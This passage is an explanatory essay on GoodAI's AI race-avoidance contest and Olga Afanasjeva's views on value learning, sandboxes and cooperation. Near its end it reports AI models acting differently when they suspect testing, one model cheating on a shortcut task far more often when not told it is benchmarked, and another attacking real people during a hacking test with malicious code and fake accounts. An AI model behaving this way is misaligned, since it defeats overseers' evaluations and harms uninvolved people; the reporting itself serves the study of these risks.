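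Many AIs together could stop any one of them from taking over, much as an immune system stops a cell from growing without limit. Differences between their goals would also protect against a mistake in any one of them, although some AIs might still have goals that harm people.

Turchin and Denkenberger also listed ways to make a race safer, such as reducing hostility and changing the number of teams. Another was to change what the participants believe, since a race is more dangerous if they all think the winner takes everything. This point supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection.

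Their most practical idea was to sell safety methods as a product. Developers would want a reliable way to control their own AI, so the plan wouldn't require rivals to trust each other. But nobody had such a method to sell, and a buyer could use one to make an AI serve selfish goals.

In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, Worley proposed a voluntary industry body like those that oversee doctors and lawyers in the US. A version from October 2018 makes the case with a simple game. Two companies each spend $1 trillion to develop general AI, and the market for it is worth $4 trillion. If one company develops it first, it takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes a $1 trillion profit.

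Now suppose they agree to cooperate, but either can secretly race.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | gains $1 trillion | loses $1 trillion |
| Company races | gains $3 trillion | gains $1 trillion |

A company gains $2 trillion more by racing, whatever its rival does, so the industry body would have to make racing cost more than that. Worley suggested combining inspections, contractual fines, public shaming, shared discoveries and the forced shutdown of any general AI built outside the agreement.

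On these numbers, the companies also have no financial reason to set up a voluntary body that could fine them trillions. Each earns $1 trillion whether both cooperate or both race, and the harm from unsafe AI falls on humanity and doesn't appear in their accounts. Worley acknowledged that governments might have to enforce some of the penalties, and that armed forces might be racing too. He suggested pairing the industry body with an intergovernmental one, such as the UN. He also warned that the industry body could keep out qualified researchers, or make it look as if more was being done about safety than really was.

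Both entries clarified the problem, but neither showed how to get rivals to accept an authority strong enough to restrain them. The judges concluded that none of the submissions was a complete and robust solution.

### What happened to the Challenge

According to GoodAI, five of the prize winners discussed their ideas at the Human-Level AI conference in August 2018, on a panel that also included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yampolskiy and Irakli Beridze of the United Nations. Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. A revised version of Turchin and Denkenberger's entry, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), appeared in the journal the following February.

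GoodAI had planned to repeat the gradual learning round in 2018 and then to hold another round on the AI race with measurable targets and tests of robustness, but it seems to have done neither. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* describes a contest of two rounds with 72 submissions in total, the sum of 13 in round one and 59 in round two. GoodAI did support the Animal-AI Olympics, which set AI agents tasks from research on animal intelligence, but GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* credits other institutions with organising it.

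The cash prizes for the two rounds came to $22,000, or 0.44% of the $5 million fund. Round one had no winner, but even if GoodAI had awarded every prize on offer, it would have paid only $65,000, or 1.3%. The rest depended on later rounds that never took place, and no public source explains why.

Rosa later also funded outside research through GoodAI Grants, a programme separate from the contest. VentureBeat reported that by 2021 he had given more than $650,000 to nine projects through the programme. That was about 30 times as much as the contest paid out.

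Games developed elsewhere came closest to the robustness test that the judges wanted. At the time of the Tokyo workshop, Avin was adapting the video game *Civilization 5* to include superintelligence, and the participants wondered whether games could help people understand the race. He later worked on *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

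Races usually developed. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so "winners take all" was more common than a single winner. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI, much as Turchin and Denkenberger had feared. Cooperation usually took government intervention, and players often cheated on agreements. This counts against a purely voluntary body like Worley's, but supports his view that governments would have to be involved.

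The games are limited evidence about real races because the designers built race conditions into them, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the findings come from the recollections of three people who ran them. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement can fail once people have a reason to break it. GoodAI's judges could only try to imagine such failures from a written proposal.

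## Her views on values, safety and cooperation

Afanasjeva made her case for GoodAI's round on the AI race in *How to Create Good AI*, a column for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank that spells her name Afanasieva. The column is undated, but she invites readers to enter the round, so it almost certainly dates from between January and May 2018, when GoodAI was taking entries. Her connection with the council may have come from the OpenTalks.AI conference of 7 to 9 February, where she joined a session on AI and global security that the council helped organise. The slides from her talk at the conference went online on 1 March.

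She wrote most of her publications about the AI race with co-authors. The best evidence of her own opinions is the column and two interviews, one apparently from late 2017 and the other from August 2018. But even in the column, she introduces the central claim with "At GoodAI we believe".

### Why an AI would have to learn its values

She says narrow AI has values only in the sense that it reproduces the biases of the people who designed it and produced its data, as when a system picks up a racial bias in training. A general AI would have to solve problems nobody had prepared it for and improve its own ways of learning, so its designers couldn't settle everything in advance.

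For that reason, she thought, developers can't simply program human values in as fixed rules. Such rules break down in a world that is "rarely black and white", whereas people who understand the principles behind their culture's rules can apply them to new cases. That summer she gave Velinger the example of a robot asked to fetch something from another room, which shouldn't break through the wall to get it. A programmer could forbid breaking walls, but would then need a rule about doors, another about people standing in the way, and so on. A robot that understood how people fetch things wouldn't need a separate rule for each case.

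She also wanted an AI's values to be able to change. Past centuries accepted slavery and limited people's freedom because of their skin colour or sex, and few people today would want to live by rules that a programmer had written then. She thought it would be unwise to stop an AI from discovering "even better value systems than we have today".

Her proposal was closer to an education. The AI would first need to be capable of gradual learning, which the Challenge's first round had tested for without finding a winner. Researchers would then build increasingly complex virtual environments and decide what the AI encountered and when. They would keep it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, until it was ready for the real world, much as parents do with children. She thought teaching and testing the AI might be far more tedious than developing the basic algorithm.

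The slavery example shows a problem with this plan. An AI that learned its values from a slave-owning society in 1750 would probably have learned to accept slavery. An AI that learns from a society copies its faults along with its principles, just as her narrow system copied a racial bias. So the AI also needs a way to improve on its teachers' values without making them worse.

### Who decides what counts as better

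Afanasjeva wrote that people must set the AI on "a right value learning trajectory", but she didn't explain how anyone would recognise one. Slavery is a persuasive example because we judge the change in hindsight, by the values it produced. A slaveholder in 1750 would have thought an AI faulty if it concluded that slavery was wrong, and he would have had it retrained. The people supervising a future AI would be in his position. If it reached a moral view that appalled them, they couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether it understood morality better than they did or had gone wrong.

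They could insist on approving every change, but that would block the improvements people are least ready for, and a very capable AI might still talk them into a bad change. It might be better to let the AI argue for new values but not act on them until people had debated them at length. Abolition came about somewhat like this, through decades of debate among people who could argue back, though it also took revolts and a war. She doesn't suggest such an arrangement in the column, but it is compatible with what she wrote.

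In Afanasjeva's view, AI researchers would choose the curriculum and teach the skills and heuristics that "we deem useful and beneficial". She wanted the result to spread "the good values that we have in common across cultures", which assumes that cultures share enough good values to form a curriculum.

She had been more careful a little earlier, in the report on the Tokyo workshop, which Rosa announced on 4 December 2017 in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*. In the workshop report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership pointed out that people disagree even about human rights and privacy. They thought someone should address the question of universal values before trying to align an AI with them. Philosophers have debated that question for more than two thousand years, so this precondition is difficult for a company that wants to move quickly.

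One way round the problem is to teach less. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favoured giving AIs prosocial drives over promoting a particular moral view, and suggested training them to help users reflect on their own values. That would leave fewer disputed questions to settle. Somebody would still have to decide which drives are prosocial and what the AI should do for a user whose values are cruel, but those questions seem more manageable than the whole of morality.

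### From values to cooperation

On the race to general AI, she argued in the column that whoever creates it will directly influence its values, and that the AI will give its owners such an advantage that those values "would ultimately dominate our universe". She said the advantage could go to a completely new or otherwise weak player, and she couldn't rule out a rogue one. She also repeated GoodAI's warning about hasty deployment. She proposed that developers build the next generation of AI together, share the benefits, and jointly lead the work on value learning and safety.

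But her premise also gives developers a reason to race, since a company that believes the winner's values will rule the universe, and that its own are better than its rivals', will want to win. In the 2013 race model's terms, her premise raises the enmity between teams. Joint development could reduce that enmity, since a company has less to fear from a curriculum it helped write. The companies would first have to agree on a curriculum, though, and everybody outside them would still have no say.

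She also assumed that developers can give an AI the values they choose. If they can't, the first general AI might spread values that nobody chose. This is a better argument for cooperation than the one in the column, because even a company sure that its own values are good would then want help and more time.

Afanasjeva ended by asking how co-development would work in practice and whether there was a better way. She hadn't worked out the answers, and referred readers to the contest for them. The subject came up again at a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute. That meeting was the basis for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on coordination between great powers by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020).

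### Sandboxes, shutdown buttons and human values

In August 2018 Velinger asked her whether developers would have to keep a general AI in a box, with no direct connection to the internet. She called that "one safeguard" and compared it to testing a self-driving car for many hours on a closed course before letting it onto the street. But she thought the design had to be safe from the start, and that teaching the AI human values mattered more than sandboxes and emergency shutdown buttons.

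She gave Velinger little explanation for that order, but there is a good reason for it. An AI is of limited use while it stays in a box, and a shutdown button works only if somebody notices the problem in time. An AI with good values would still have them outside the box and when nobody was watching.

Developers now do a version of what she wanted. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it wrote, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants them to have. In a passage that cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Her plan depends on this consistency, because whoever decides when the AI is ready to leave the sandbox must judge mostly by its behaviour inside it.

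Anthropic checked how far this holds for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its strongest models, with tools that read its internal activity during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema objected, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

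A small experiment on a sister model, Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat by taking a shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it compares the models in only one environment. Still, a developer who had seen only the 7% result would have thought Fable 5.2 much better behaved than it was.

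An incident in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with her ranking. During a test of hacking skills at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

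So an AI can correctly say that an action is harmful and still take it. A teacher who tested only whether the AI understood human values would not catch this.

After the incident, AISI (2026) tightened its sandboxes and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Afanasjeva's order of importance still makes sense as a long-term aim, because people will want to use general AI outside a box, but it is backwards as a guide to what to rely on now. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

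### How soon, and by what route

In Radio Prague's *Future of robotics and artificial intelligence debated at Prague conference*, apparently from late 2017, Afanasjeva said of general AI, "We don't really know how far off it is." By the following August she saw reason for optimism that it wasn't too far away. She told Velinger that researchers had found no physical limit that would make it impossible, and that somebody might discover an algorithm that pushed the field ahead. The lack of a physical limit shows only that general AI is possible, not that it is near.

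She cited the survey of conference attendees rather than giving a date of her own. When Velinger mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting early dates, she said his predictions had often been correct but added, "we'll see."

The optimists in that survey expected human-level AI by 2028, and they may be right. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments delay it, and human-level AI would presumably come first. But METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, was uncertain in September but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which human-level AI could presumably do.

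Her expectations about how general AI would be reached have held up less well. She thought it would have to work much more as people do, "at least initially", and so learn from few examples. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues had left this open, listing both the assumption that general AI would need large datasets and the assumption that it would not. Developers first train today's strongest models to predict text, using far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime, and then train them further on particular tasks and on how to behave.

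Yet the finished models can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training, which is something like what she described. She was right that this ability would matter, but developers achieved it largely by using more data and computing power rather than through the more human way of learning she had hoped for.

This also changes the problem of teaching values. In her plan, the AI would get the right information at the right time, like a well-brought-up child. A language model is first trained on a vast range of text, including cruel books, and is taught morals afterwards, so its developers have to shape a system that has already absorbed many value systems, good and bad.

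### Wanting general AI fast while warning of a race

Chklovski (2018) noted in *The General AI Challenge*, an interview with Rosa, that GoodAI was still in a hurry while its contest on the AI race was open. Afanasjeva gave the reason in her slides from the same period, calling general AI "the ultimate leverage in solving humanity's direst problems". If she was right, every year of delay leaves people with problems that AI could have solved. That is a serious reason to hurry, but every other developer has the same reason.

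She was also enthusiastic about AI that searches for better algorithms to improve itself, which she listed among the "good trends" in AI for Radio Prague. This was a modest research method in 2017, but it could make a race much faster. By November 2026, Amodei wanted a law limiting how fast AI could improve itself.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is in the Tokyo report. Rosa and colleagues wrote that a race can develop whatever the participants' motives, and their first example was developers who want transformative AI "as fast as possible to help humanity". GoodAI described itself in nearly the same way, so it wasn't claiming that its good intentions kept it out of the race. It could work fast under the existing rules and argue for better ones, just as a business can campaign for a higher tax rate while paying only what it owes. Rosa and colleagues also called for a future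 in which it is "okay to come second", and a company as small as GoodAI had an obvious interest in that.

Another possible defence, based on the column, is that GoodAI could hurry with the basic algorithm and be patient with teaching and testing, if those take longer. But a company is likely to feel the most pressure to cut corners once it has a working system and rivals close behind, and Afanasjeva herself warned that competition could cause hasty deployment. GoodAI also couldn't argue that it was too small to matter, since she thought a weak or unknown player might take the lead.

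A promise to slow down would have made these defences stronger, but neither the column nor the Tokyo report names a condition under which GoodAI would do so. The workshop reports also express caution about regulation, the most obvious way to hold everyone to the same speed. Afanasjeva and colleagues hoped that openness would reduce "regulation over-shooting" that could hinder research, and the Tokyo report compared excessive rules to a total ban on alcohol, which may only drive drinking underground. Bad rules can do that, but GoodAI's approach then depended largely on voluntary cooperation, and in the column Afanasjeva was still looking for a strong incentive to cooperate.
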